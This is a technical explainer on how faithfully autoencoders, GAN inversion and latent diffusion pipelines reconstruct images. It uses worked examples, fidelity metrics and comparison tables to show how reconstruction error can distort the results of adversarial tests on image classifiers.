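# How faithfully autoencoders and generative models reconstruct images, and what this does to adversarial tests

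## How a reconstruction pipeline enters an adversarial test

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an image built to make the classifier return a wrong label. Researchers build such images to learn what an attacker could do to a deployed system and to find rare faults. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion trials, whereas a deliberate search may find it.

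The simplest adversarial test slightly changes a photograph's pixels. Many newer tests instead pass the photograph through a generative model (a network trained to produce images), which condenses it into a short list of numbers. The tester alters these numbers, and the model turns them back into a picture. Hardly any model does this without loss, so the picture would differ from the photograph even if the tester left the numbers unchanged. The classifier being tested may react to that difference as well as to the attack.

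### Attacks and budgets

Carlini and colleagues define an adversarial example for a natural image x as an image x′ that the classifier mislabels and whose distance from x is at most ε. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the test allows. Some researchers also require that the classifier label x correctly. An attack success rate, the share of test images the classifier mislabels after the attack, therefore means little unless the tester states which images were counted.

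The L∞ and L2 norms are the most common ways of measuring the distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, which is the straight-line distance. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. For example, a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels holds 196,608 values, each from 0 to 1. Changing one value by 0.1 exceeds an L∞ limit of 0.05, but the L2 size of the change is only 0.1. Changing every value by 0.05 stays within that limit, but has an L2 size of about 22.

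Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim model, the classifier under test. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's weights and can compute which pixel changes raise its error fastest. In a transfer attack, the attacker works on a surrogate, a different classifier they have full access to, and hopes the result also fools the victim. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the victim and learns from its responses, which may be a score for every label (a score-based attack) or only the top label (a decision-based attack). *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers decision-based attacks the most practical threat, because commercial services typically return only labels. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022)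 gives a price of $0.001 per query on the image-recognition service Clarifai, so an attack of 20,000 queries costs about $20.

### From raw image to code and back

An autoencoder has an encoder network E, which maps an image x to a latent code z, and a decoder network D, which maps a code back to an image. The code is a list of numbers, usually much shorter than the list of pixels. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes running the two networks in sequence, x̂ = D(E(x)), as the basic operation of input reconstruction. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the type that most current image generators use, the encoder returns a mean and a spread for each number in the code, then draws a random value from that distribution. Two passes over the same photograph can give slightly different reconstructions unless the tester always uses the mean.

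A strip of four grey pixels illustrates the loss. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the raw strip is x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.7). The encoder averages each neighbouring pair to give the code z = (0.3, 0.8), and the decoder writes each number twice to give x̂ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8). The strip is still dark on the left and light on the right, but the variation within each half is gone. Every pixel is off by 0.1, so the reconstruction error is 0.1 in the L∞ norm and 0.2 in the L2 norm. This decoder can only produce strips whose pixels match in pairs. Those strips are its range, and x lies outside it, so no code can reproduce x.

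A latent-space attack changes the code to some z′ and decodes it, so that the tested image is x_adv = D(z′). If the attacker shifts the strip's code to z′ = (0.32, 0.78), the result is x_adv = (0.32, 0.32, 0.78, 0.78). Three images are now in play, and the total change from the raw image has two parts:

x_adv − x = (x_adv − x̂) + (x̂ − x)

The attacker chose the part in the first bracket. The part in the second was there before the attack started.

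Real pipelines have the same structure at a larger scale, though model families differ in what they lose. Na and colleagues represent face photographs of 1024 × 1024 pixels, about 3.1 million numbers each, by codes of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers for StyleGAN2, which generates realistic images. Some pipelines do more between encoding and decoding. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), the attack adds random noise to the code, and a network guided by a text prompt then estimates the noise and subtracts it before the decoder runs. A fair comparison in such a case uses an unattacked image that has gone through the same noising and denoising, since otherwise the damage from those steps would be attributed to the attack.

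### Measures of fidelity

Testers report the size of the change, from whichever source, in four common measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) comes from the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixel values, with MAX as the largest value a pixel can take:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE), in decibels (dB)

For the strip, the MSE is 0.01 and MAX is 1, so the reconstruction has a PSNR of 10 · log₁₀(100) = 20 dB. A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and identical images have an infinite PSNR.

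The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images in brightness, contrast and pattern and averages the results. Identical images score 1. SSIM penalizes blur only lightly, and blur is a common product of lossy reconstruction. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) found that pairs of image patches that are close by SSIM but far apart in a neural network's internal features generally contain some blur. PSNR has a similar weakness, because blur that is obvious to the eye can add little squared error.

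Zhang and colleagues proposed the learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which compares two images by feeding both to a network trained for another visual task. It rescales the responses at several layers, takes the squared differences with a weight for each channel, averages over positions and sums over layers. A score of zero means no difference. They tested such measures against the judgments of people who chose which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. A person would agree with the collected judgments 73.9% of the time on average. Measures based on unmodified classification networks matched them 67.0 to 68.9% of the time, a modest improvement over SSIM's 63.1%. LPIPS often runs on a standard classifier, so in adversarial tests it may not be independent of a victim model with a similar architecture.

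The Fréchet inception distance (FID) works on sets of images. As *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) defines it, a classifier called Inception turns every image into a list of features, and the measure compares the mean m and covariance matrix C of the features in the two sets:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low FID means that the two sets of images are similar overall. It does not measure whether each reconstruction resembles its own raw image, because the score is the same however reconstructions and originals are paired. The original procedure used 50,000 generated images, so values from much smaller test sets are not comparable with published ones.

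In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) report all four measures for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They passed the photographs through the VAE of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, at 256 × 256 pixels, first without an attack and then with one they optimised on the surrogate ResNet-50.

| Measure | Identical images | Reconstruction only | After the attack |
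|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | infinite | 25.98 | 22.26 |
| SSIM | 1 | 0.8425 | 0.7415 |
| LPIPS | 0 | 0.1183 | 0.2346 |
| FID | 0 | 34.57 | 96.91 |

A PSNR of 25.98 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05 per pixel value, or 13 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attack's budget is meant to limit each change to 16 steps, so reconstruction alone typically changes a pixel value by nearly as much as the budget allows. The attacked images have an average PSNR of 22.26 dB. Some of their pixel values must exceed the budget, because the PSNR could not fall below 24.05 dB if every change stayed within 16 steps. Shaar and colleagues penalise changes over the budget but do not forbid them.

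### Why testers use generative models anyway

The oldest reason is that the changes can look natural. Pixel attacks tend to leave fine noise not found in real photographs, while a change to a code may alter a face's hairstyle or the slant of a digit. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the distance limit and searched a generator's codes for images that people would assign to one class and the classifier to another. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could succeed on at most 5.8% of images. Their images succeeded 88.8% of the time. They note that the guarantee still holds, because it covers a different threat. They started from random codes, so they had no raw image to reconstruct. Reconstruction error arises when a tester instead wants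 natural-looking changes to a particular photograph.

Whether adversarial images look natural also needs to be tested. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* says its pipeline preserves radiographic realism because the changes stay among images that the model can produce, but an image can look like a real X-ray and still differ from this patient's X-ray. Shaar and colleagues asked eight people whether single images were original or modified. The participants judged untouched photographs to be original 91.5% of the time, compared with 19.0% for images from the latent-space attack and 19.2% for those from GI-FGSM, an ordinary pixel attack. DiffAttack, another attack that uses a generative model, reached 57.0%. The sample is tiny, but the results don't support the idea that decoding an altered code is enough to make the alteration invisible.

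Transfer to other classifiers is a stronger reason. Fine pixel noise often exploits quirks of the surrogate, and resizing an image can destroy it. Decoders tend to turn small code changes into broad, smooth (low-frequency) ones, and Shaar and colleagues argue that these exploit features that different classifiers share. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their attack fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which has a quite different design, on 71.3% of images, against 49.5% for the best competing method. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because their images have nearly three times that competitor's mean squared error relative to the raw photographs, and their frequency analysis uses x_adv − x, which includes the reconstruction error. But the size of the changes can't fully explain the better transfer, since DiffAttack makes changes almost as large and transfers far worse.

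Query attacks can use a decoder to shrink the search space. An attacker who sees only outputs has to estimate useful directions by trial, and in the standard analysis, ten times as many values to vary require about ten times as many steps for the same accuracy. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) cut the average number of queries by at least 93% compared with an earlier method that estimated the effect of each pixel value separately. Part of the saving came from a better estimator, and a plain image resizer in place of the trained decoder also helped noticeably, though less. *AutoZOOM* decodes only the perturbation and adds it to the original photograph, so it shrinks the search without reconstructing x. Khine and colleagues point out that the range of a decoder may contain no adversarial image within a tight budget of the raw one, in which case the restricted search wastes its queries.

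### Four claims that a test may support

A tester who publishes a success rate from such a pipeline could mean any of the following.

1. The victim errs on x_adv.
2. x_adv is within a stated distance of the raw image x.
3. The attack caused the error, and the reconstruction did not.
4. The result holds for raw images in general.

The four-pixel strip can separate them. Suppose the victim uses a crude rule that labels a strip "two-tone" if its third pixel exceeds its first by more than 0.55, and "uniform" otherwise. The budget is 0.05 in the L∞ norm.

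| Image | Pixels | Third minus first | Victim's label | Largest change from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.70 | two-tone | 0 |
| x̂ | 0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.50 | uniform | 0.10 |
| x_adv | 0.32, 0.32, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.46 | uniform | 0.12 |

The victim misclassifies x_adv, since a strip with halves at 0.32 and 0.78 is plainly two-tone, however it was produced. Calling this an error depends on knowing the true label, and when the change is large, we can't assume a decoded image has the same label as the original photograph. Song and colleagues had five people label each generated image and took the majority vote.

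The distance claim fails. The attacker moved each pixel by only 0.02 from the reconstruction, so a tester who measures from the reconstruction will report a change well inside the budget. The change from the raw strip x is 0.12. A better attack would not have helped, because every strip this decoder can produce is at least 0.10 from x, and a bound on the total change has to allow for that distance.

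The claim about the cause fails too, because the victim already mislabels x̂. A reconstruction-only control, in which the victim labels unattacked reconstructions, would reveal this. Na and colleagues' attack requires the classifier to give the raw image and its reconstruction the same label. But a reconstruction can keep the same label and still account for most of the fall in the victim's score. If the victim's threshold were 0.48 instead of 0.55, it would label x̂ correctly and x_adv wrongly, so the attack would appear to have caused the error. Yet the reconstruction would still account for 0.20 of the fall from 0.70 to 0.46, and the attack for 0.04.

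For raw images in general, the strip is a counterexample. With the threshold back at 0.55, every strip within 0.05 of x has a first pixel of at most 0.25 and a third pixel of at least 0.85. The difference is at least 0.60, so the victim labels the strip correctly. The test still records a success, even though no change to this image within the budget could have fooled the victim.

The result of an otherwise sound test may not generalize to other images. The smooth strip (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) survives encoding and decoding exactly, and the victim labels it correctly. Changing its code to (0.23, 0.77) produces an image only 0.03 from the raw one, which the victim mislabels. The attack alone causes this error, so the result is sound for smooth strips, but it does not hold for x. Real autoencoders also reconstruct some images better than others. *DNA* (2026), a method for tracing generated images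 to the model that made them, relies on a VAE reconstructing images like its training data with little error and changing others noticeably. An attack's success rate on photographs that reconstruct well may therefore not apply to those that reconstruct poorly.

Shaar and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may exclude effective attacks that need fine-grained pixel changes. A victim model that withstands every decoded image may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who edits the pixels directly.

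## Choosing a pipeline: what each kind of model changes in the image

Testers usually start from a generative model that someone else trained to make attractive pictures, with little need for it to reproduce a particular photograph exactly. Different types of model lose information at different points, and the amount lost varies greatly. With some models, reconstruction alone changes the image by several times a typical perturbation budget.

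### Variational autoencoders

A VAE loses information first because its code, the bottleneck, is small. The encoder reduces the image to a coarse grid, with c numbers (channels) for each block of f × f pixels. A block has 3f² colour values, so the image holds 3f²/c times as many numbers as the code. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL has f = 8 and c = 4, a compression ratio of 48. Two later generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, use 16 channels on the same grid, which lowers the ratio to 12. A patch of clear sky can be reconstructed well at either ratio because a few numbers describe it, but a patch of small print may need more numbers than the code holds.

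The noise added to the code removes further detail. During training, the decoder receives z = μ + σn, where μ and σ are the encoder's mean and spread for each number in the code, and n is drawn afresh from a standard normal distribution. If two images have codes that differ by much less than σ, the decoder receives nearly the same input for both and cannot learn to reproduce the difference. Using the mean at test time doesn't restore this detail, because the decoder was trained on noisy codes.

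The training objective determines what the decoder puts in place of the missing detail. Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RoAR-VAE*, list four terms in the standard version. With a weight λ on each of the last three, it is

L = L_pixel + λ₁ L_perceptual + λ₂ L_KL + λ₃ L_adversarial

The pixel term is the average absolute or squared difference between x and x̂. The perceptual term is usually LPIPS. The third term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of each code number lies from a standard normal:

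KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL term in a VAE's loss reaches zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that held for every image, the code would carry no information about the image, so this term works against reconstruction. Developers accept it because it keeps the codes in a compact region from which a generator can sample. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, name such over-regularisation as one reason why VAEs have to trade reconstruction against generation. They prefer deterministic autoencoders, which map each image to a single code, though they still add Gaussian noise to the codes during training.

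The adversarial term comes from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell reconstructions from real photographs, while the decoder is trained to make that harder. It is unrelated to adversarial attacks on a victim model.

This last term is the main source of invented texture. The four-pixel strip x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.7) has the code (0.3, 0.8), which records the average of each pair but not which pixel is darker. Suppose that in real strips one pixel of every pair lies 0.1 below the average and the other 0.1 above, in either order with equal probability. Training on squared error alone produces the decoder already described, which writes the average twice and has a mean squared error of 0.01. But the two pixels of a real pair are never equal, so a discriminator would detect the reconstruction. A heavily weighted adversarial term instead produces a decoder whose strips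 all look real, because it writes (0.2, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.2) for the first pair and treats the second the same way. Half the time the order is right and the error is zero; otherwise both pixels are off by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04. The average is 0.02, twice that of the blurred version, and the PSNR falls from 20 to about 17 dB.

The perceptual term tends to have the same effect, but more weakly. Deep features often respond more to the presence of a texture than to the exact position of each thread or leaf, so a decoder can lower the loss by producing the right type of texture, even with its details in the wrong places.

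### Codebooks

A vector-quantised autoencoder adds a rounding step. The encoder produces a vector at each grid position, and the model replaces this vector with the closest entry in a learned list, the codebook (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025, *VTBench*). The code is then a grid of whole numbers, or tokens, which suits generators that work like language models. With a codebook of 16,384 entries, a 16 × 16 grid takes 448 bytes, while the raw pixels of a 256 × 256 image take 196,608.

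A larger codebook should make the rounding finer, but training often leaves most of its entries unused (codebook collapse). Some designs convert each vector to binary values instead of using a codebook. Others round, then encode the remaining error at a series of finer scales. On 100 images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, Lin and colleagues measured 37.6 dB for the larger version of Infinity, which combines both ideas, and 28.6 dB for the 16-fold version of LlamaGen, which has an ordinary codebook. The continuous autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 reached 38.5 and 41.5 dB.

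Codebook models usually assign the closest entries to an image, but other entries can reconstruct it better. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) keeps existing models and changes only the assignment rule. The usual rule gives sharp detail that is partly wrong, for example in the letters of a sign, while the alternative preserves structure but smooths fine texture. The alternative lowered the reconstruction FID (rFID), the FID between a set of reconstructions and the raw images, by 11 to 42% on eleven of twelve models and raised it by 10% on the twelfth. Because a published figure for a codebook model depends on both the model and its assignment rule, a tester needs to know both.

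Rounding also makes it harder to control the size of an attack. A small change to the encoder's output may leave every token the same, so that the decoded image doesn't change, or it may switch a token, which changes a whole patch at once.

### Inverting a GAN

The generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), such as StyleGAN2, comes without an encoder. To use it on a photograph, the tester must search for a code w whose output G(w) resembles that photograph. One approach runs gradient descent separately for each image, typically on

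w* = argmin ‖x − G(w)‖² + λ · LPIPS(x, G(w))

One approach trains an encoder once on many images, then computes the code for each new image in a single pass. Hybrid methods start from that code and refine it.

A search that reproduces a photograph more exactly can give a less useful code. During training, StyleGAN2 mostly receives a single vector of 512 numbers, which it passes to all 18 of its layer inputs. Inversion methods often allow a different vector at each input, which gives the 9,216 numbers in the attack by Na and colleagues. This lets a search match photographs that no single vector can reproduce, but the resulting combination of vectors may be unlike any used in training, and a small change to such a code may not produce another natural face. Na and colleagues rejected per-image optimisation for this reason. They found that it overfits severely and that an attack that starts from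 an overfitted code can fail, so they used pSp, a trained encoder, and accepted less exact reconstructions.

Their published distances leave out how much reconstruction itself changes the photograph. After 3,000 queries against a gender classifier, they report an LPIPS of 0.041 for their attack, measured from the reconstruction, and 0.181 for the pixel attack HSJA, measured from the raw photograph.

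A GAN also can't accurately reconstruct an image outside its generator's range, however thorough the search for a latent code. For example, a generator trained on aligned portraits may have no latent code that reproduces a hand in front of the mouth or an unusual hat well.

### Latent diffusion

A latent diffusion model has an autoencoder on the outside and a denoising network on the inside. The network learns to remove noise from codes in many small steps, so it can begin with pure noise and end with the code of a new image. To alter an existing photograph, a tester first has to find a noisy code from which the denoising steps lead back to it. The standard method is DDIM inversion, after a sampler that adds no fresh randomness. One DDIM denoising step is

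z_{t−1} = a_t z_t + b_t ε(z_t, t)

Here z_t is the code at noise level t, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and a_t and b_t are constants from the noise schedule. Solving for the noisier code gives

z_t = [z_{t−1} − b_t ε(z_t, t)] / a_t

This needs the noise estimate at z_t, the very code the tester is looking for. DDIM inversion uses ε(z_{t−1}, t) in its place. Denoising the resulting code ẑ_t then gives

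z_{t−1} + b_t [ε(ẑ_t, t) − ε(z_{t−1}, t)]

The round trip is exact only if the noise estimate is the same at the two neighbouring codes, which it rarely is.

The error builds up over repeated steps. In a simple example, the code is a single number, a_t = 1, b_t = −0.1, and the noise estimate equals the code itself. Inversion then multiplies the code by 1.1 and denoising multiplies it by 0.9, so a code of 1 comes back as 0.99. After five steps in each direction it comes back as 0.951, and after 20 as 0.818. Replacing the five steps with ten of half the size (b_t = −0.05) reduces the error from 4.9% to 2.5% but doubles the computing time.

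Guidance makes the mismatch worse. Image generators follow a text prompt p more closely when they exaggerate its influence:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + w[ε(p) − ε(∅)]

where ∅ stands for an empty prompt and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 this is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. If a tester inverts at w = 1 and denoises at a higher w, each denoising step picks up an additional b_t(w − 1)[ε(p) − ε(∅)], and the codes drift away from the path that the inversion took.

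Null-text optimisation corrects most of this drift. The network receives the empty prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that the tester can change. The tester records the codes along the inversion path, then at each denoising step adjusts the embedding by gradient descent until the step's output is close to the recorded code. The path starts at the encoder's output, E(x), so a perfect correction returns exactly E(x).

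Decoding the latent E(x) produces the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction x̂ rather than the raw image. The error in x̂ is therefore the minimum error for every attack that ends with an ordinary decoder. The exceptions are models with an exact inverse, such as normalising flows or the pixel-exact autoencoder in *Lossless Latent Diffusion Models* (2026).

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole chain on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It takes Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 20 steps and w = 2.5, inverts only the last five steps, and optimises the empty-prompt embedding to reconstruct each photograph. Inverting so few steps leaves most of the layout in the code and lets less error accumulate. Six query attacks then alter the codes during denoising.

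Their results suggest that the pipeline accounts for much of the measured change. The weakest attack, Latent-SimBA, reduces the victim models' average accuracy from 89.4% to 79.6%, and its images have a PSNR of 24.5 dB relative to the raw photographs. Latent-ZOsignSGD reduces accuracy to 21.3%, with a PSNR of 23.3 dB. The squared error of Latent-SimBA's images is therefore about three quarters that of Latent-ZOsignSGD's, even though the attack is much weaker. SimBA tries changing one number in the latent code at a time, so it probably did not cause most of that error itself. Measuring unattacked reconstructions from the same pipeline would show how much of the error comes from the pipeline.

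### The perception–distortion trade-off

Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli gave the conflict in the strip example a general form in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018). They define distortion as the expected difference between a reconstruction and its own raw image. Perceptual quality, in their sense, depends on how far the distribution of all reconstructions lies from the distribution of real images. The best realism available at distortion D is then

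P(D) = min d(p_x, p_x̂), subject to E[Δ(x, x̂)] ≤ D

where Δ measures the difference between two images, d measures the distance between two distributions, and the minimum runs over all ways of reconstructing the image from the same incomplete information. A low P means high realism. They proved that P(D) never rises as D grows. Where the curve is falling, a decoder at its limit can get closer to the raw images only by producing less realistic ones. The trade-off exists for every measure of distortion, though some make it milder. For squared error, perfect realism costs at most a doubling, or 3 dB, which is what the strip lost.

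Current autoencoders aren't at this limit, so a better design can improve both sides at once. But their developers want to generate new pictures, and will often favour realism if they have to choose. Yue and colleagues compared generators built on two autoencoders: VA-VAE, which is designed to make codes easy to generate, and FLUX.1's. The VA-VAE generators averaged 61.7 on three image-generation benchmarks and the FLUX.1 ones 52.9, but VA-VAE's reconstructions were almost 5 dB worse than those of FLUX.1's autoencoder.

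Representation autoencoders are an extreme case. Developers use a network already trained to recognise image content, such as DINOv2, as the encoder, and train a decoder to rebuild the picture from its features. *Beyond the Last Layer* (2026) reports an rFID of 0.57 for the original design, RAE, on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, but a PSNR of only 18.8 dB, which is a typical error of 29 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. *DINO-Tok* (2025) still ranks RAE well ahead of Stable Diffusion's original VAE by rFID, at 0.49 against 0.87. Recognition doesn't require exact shades and positions, so an encoder trained for it can discard them. The size of the code doesn't explain the error, because the base-sized DINOv2 turns an image into 256 vectors of 768 numbers, as many numbers as a 256 × 256 colour image has.

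FID can be just as misleading for finished attacks. Chen and colleagues include NatADiff in their comparison, which generates a new picture from a class label without using the photograph. Its pictures have an FID of 66.1, hardly worse than the 64.8 of ACA, an attack that edits the photograph. Untouched photographs score 57.8. But NatADiff's pictures have a PSNR of just 9.1 dB when compared with a photograph of the same class.

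A tester who wants the same image back should therefore choose an autoencoder by how far its output is from the raw image, measured in the norm that the test's perturbation budget uses, rather than by rFID or the quality of the pictures that a generator makes with it. Someone who trains an autoencoder for a test could also leave out the adversarial loss. *LoopVAE* (2026) trains for about 15 epochs without it and then 15 with it, and stopping after the first stage should give blurrier but more accurate images. Only running a given victim model will show whether blur affects it less than false texture does.

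### Text, faces and fine texture

An average over the whole image hides large local failures. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested how well text and faces, where people notice errors quickly, survive reconstruction. They collected 12,398 images with 76,126 words and 17,700 faces, and kept only words that a text-recognition program read correctly in the original. A word counts as preserved if the program still reads every letter correctly after reconstruction, including its case. For faces, they measured the similarity between the features that a face-recognition network extracts before and after reconstruction, where 1 means no change.

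The table gives their results at 256 × 256 pixels. They resized each image to that size, reconstructed it and enlarged it again, so the first row shows the loss from resizing alone.

| Autoencoder | Small words preserved | Large words preserved | Similarity of small faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 86.1% | 98.4% | 0.85 |
| FLUX.1 | 50.7% | 94.9% | 0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 36.3% | 92.7% | 0.43 |
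| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.9% | 70.9% | 0.18 |
| VA-VAE | 6.9% | 76.0% | 0.22 |
| DC-AE | 1.4% | 42.5% | 0.10 |
| LlamaGen, 16-fold (codebook) | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.07 |

Even the smallest characters in this test were about five pixels across, but the best autoencoder lost about half of the small words, and Stable Diffusion XL's lost more than nine in ten. In a test on road signs, licence plates or faces in a crowd, the autoencoder would damage the part of the image that the result depends on before the test began.

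PSNR and LPIPS don't reliably show whether a model preserves text. UniTok, a codebook model, preserved 44.6% of all words, compared with 34.2% for Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder, although it scored worse on both measures. Small words cover few pixels, so they have little effect on an average.

Adding text-rich images to the training data helps preserve text only slightly. When Wu and colleagues reduced the block size in their codebook models from 16 × 16 to 8 × 8 pixels, the share of preserved words rose from 3.0% to 26.0%. Training the 8 × 8 model with an extra 230,000 text-rich images raised it only to 27.5%. Yue and colleagues report that a newer autoencoder, RoAR-VAE, preserves small text 16.9 percentage points more often than FLUX.1's autoencoder. Its code has twice as many channels, which probably explains part of the gain. They also trained it to rebuild the clean image from heavily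 corrupted codes, to keep fine detail accessible.

Reconstructions also lose fine texture. Lin and colleagues assembled 100 images full of patterns and small details. At 256 × 256 pixels, the 8-fold version of LlamaGen scored 22.4 dB on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 19.2 dB on the detailed images, which means its squared error was about twice as large on the detailed ones.

Legible text doesn't guarantee that an image matches the original either. Lin and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a general AI model that can produce images, to recreate film posters exactly. Measured with a text-recognition model, its versions had an error rate of 1.8% per character, lower than the 5.2% for FLUX.1's autoencoder. But GPT-4o had in effect made new posters with the right words on them. Their PSNR was 17.8 dB, compared with 44.4 dB for FLUX.1's.

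### Current autoencoders compared

Scores from different papers are hard to combine, even when the papers report using the same dataset and resolution. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, *LoopVAE* reports a PSNR of 31.3 dB for the Stable Diffusion 3 autoencoder and 32.8 dB for that of FLUX.1. Yue and colleagues report 29.6 and 31.1 dB. FLUX.1 leads by about 1.5 dB in both papers, but Yue and colleagues' values are 1.7 dB lower, perhaps because the two teams cropped and resized the photographs differently. LPIPS varies more. *SPAE* (2026) reports 0.046 for VA-VAE on ImageNet, less than half of the 0.105 in Yue and colleagues' table. Computing LPIPS with different underlying networks could produce a gap of that size.

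The table below therefore has three groups, and values are comparable only within a group. All values are for 256 × 256 pixel images. The compression ratio is 3f²/c.

| Test | Autoencoder | f | c | Compression ratio | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokBench images (Wu and colleagues) | FLUX.1 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 25.50 | 0.11 |
| | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 24.89 | 0.13 |
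| | VA-VAE | 16 | 32 | 24 | 22.94 | 0.16 |
| | Stable Diffusion XL | 8 | 4 | 48 | 22.52 | 0.19 |
| | DC-AE (deep compression) | 32 | 32 | 96 | 20.88 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet (Yue and colleagues) | RoAR-VAE | 8 | 32 | 6 | 32.88 | 0.035 |
| | FLUX.2 | 8 | 32 | 6 | 31.52 | 0.040 |
| | FLUX.1 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 31.08 | 0.051 |
| | Stable Diffusion 3 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 29.58 | 0.069 |
| | VA-VAE | 16 | 32 | 24 | 26.26 | 0.105 |
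| ImageNet (*Beyond the Last Layer*) | RAE (representation) | 16 | 768 | 1 | 18.8 | 0.256 |

The values in the first group are low partly because they include the effect of resizing, which alone gives 27.71 dB. RoAR-VAE has an advantage in the second group because its developers trained it only on ImageNet, which is also the test dataset.

Within the first two groups, PSNR falls whenever the compression ratio rises. The ratio seems to matter more than the block size, which developers usually advertise. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares more models, also on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Its older model, with 8 × 8 blocks and 16 channels, reaches 33.4 dB. A new one with 16 × 16 blocks and 64 channels has the same ratio of 12 and reaches 32.7 dB. Doubling the channels to 128 halves the ratio and gives 35.9 dB. With 32 × 32 blocks, a version of DC-AE with 32 channels reaches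 24.8 dB, and the new models reach 29.7 dB with 128 channels and 31.1 dB with 192. The models also differ in architecture and training, so the ratio doesn't account for all of the differences in PSNR.

RAE is the exception, with a ratio of 1 and the lowest PSNR in the table, but newer representation autoencoders recover much of the detail it loses. On the same 5,000 ImageNet images, *HiRAE* (2026) gains 3.7 dB over RAEv2, a successor to RAE. The DINOv2 version of *SPAE* reaches 30.3 dB on ImageNet. *Wan-Image* (2026) reports 35.4 dB and an LPIPS of 0.010 for an ordinary VAE with 16 × 16 blocks, but it uses its own set of 5,000 images, so its result can't be ranked with the others.

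A larger code also gives the tester more numbers to search. At 256 × 256 pixels, a compression ratio of 48 leaves 4,096 numbers and a ratio of 6 leaves 32,768. So with the most faithful autoencoders, a latent-space attack loses part of the saving in queries that makes it attractive.

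## Allowing for resolution: when exact reconstruction gets harder

Most of the comparisons so far used images of 256 × 256 pixels, but many adversarial tests use larger ones. The common claim that exact reconstruction gets harder as resolution rises is reasonable for generators whose code stays nearly the same size at every resolution. A convolutional autoencoder's code grows with the image, so the reconstruction error per pixel need not rise, and in several measurements it falls.

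### Codes that stay small and codes that grow

StyleGAN2 builds an image in stages, starting at 4 × 4 pixels and doubling the width each time. Inversion methods use an extended code, called W+, with two vectors of 512 numbers for each stage. A generator for 256 × 256 images has seven stages, so its code has 14 × 512 = 7,168 numbers. The 1024 × 1024 version that Na and colleagues used has nine stages, which gives the 9,216 numbers mentioned earlier. The larger image has 16 times as many pixel values, but its code is only 29% longer, so there are about 341 pixel values per code number, compared with about 27 at the smaller size.

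Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder stores four numbers for every 8 × 8 block of pixels, so its compression ratio is 48 at any image size. The encoded image grows from 4,096 numbers for a 256 × 256 image to 65,536 for a 1024 × 1024 one.

The StyleGAN figures leave out the noise inputs. The original StyleGAN also receives a single-channel image of random noise at each layer, and Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, optimise this noise together with the style variables to reproduce a photograph. With two noise images per stage, a 1024 × 1024 generator has about 2.8 million noise numbers. Counting them as code lowers the ratio of pixel values to code numbers from 341 to about 1.1. But the noise affects only low-level detail, so it can't correct a wrong pose or a missing hat. The ratio for a StyleGAN inversion therefore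 means little unless the tester also states whether the search adjusted the noise.

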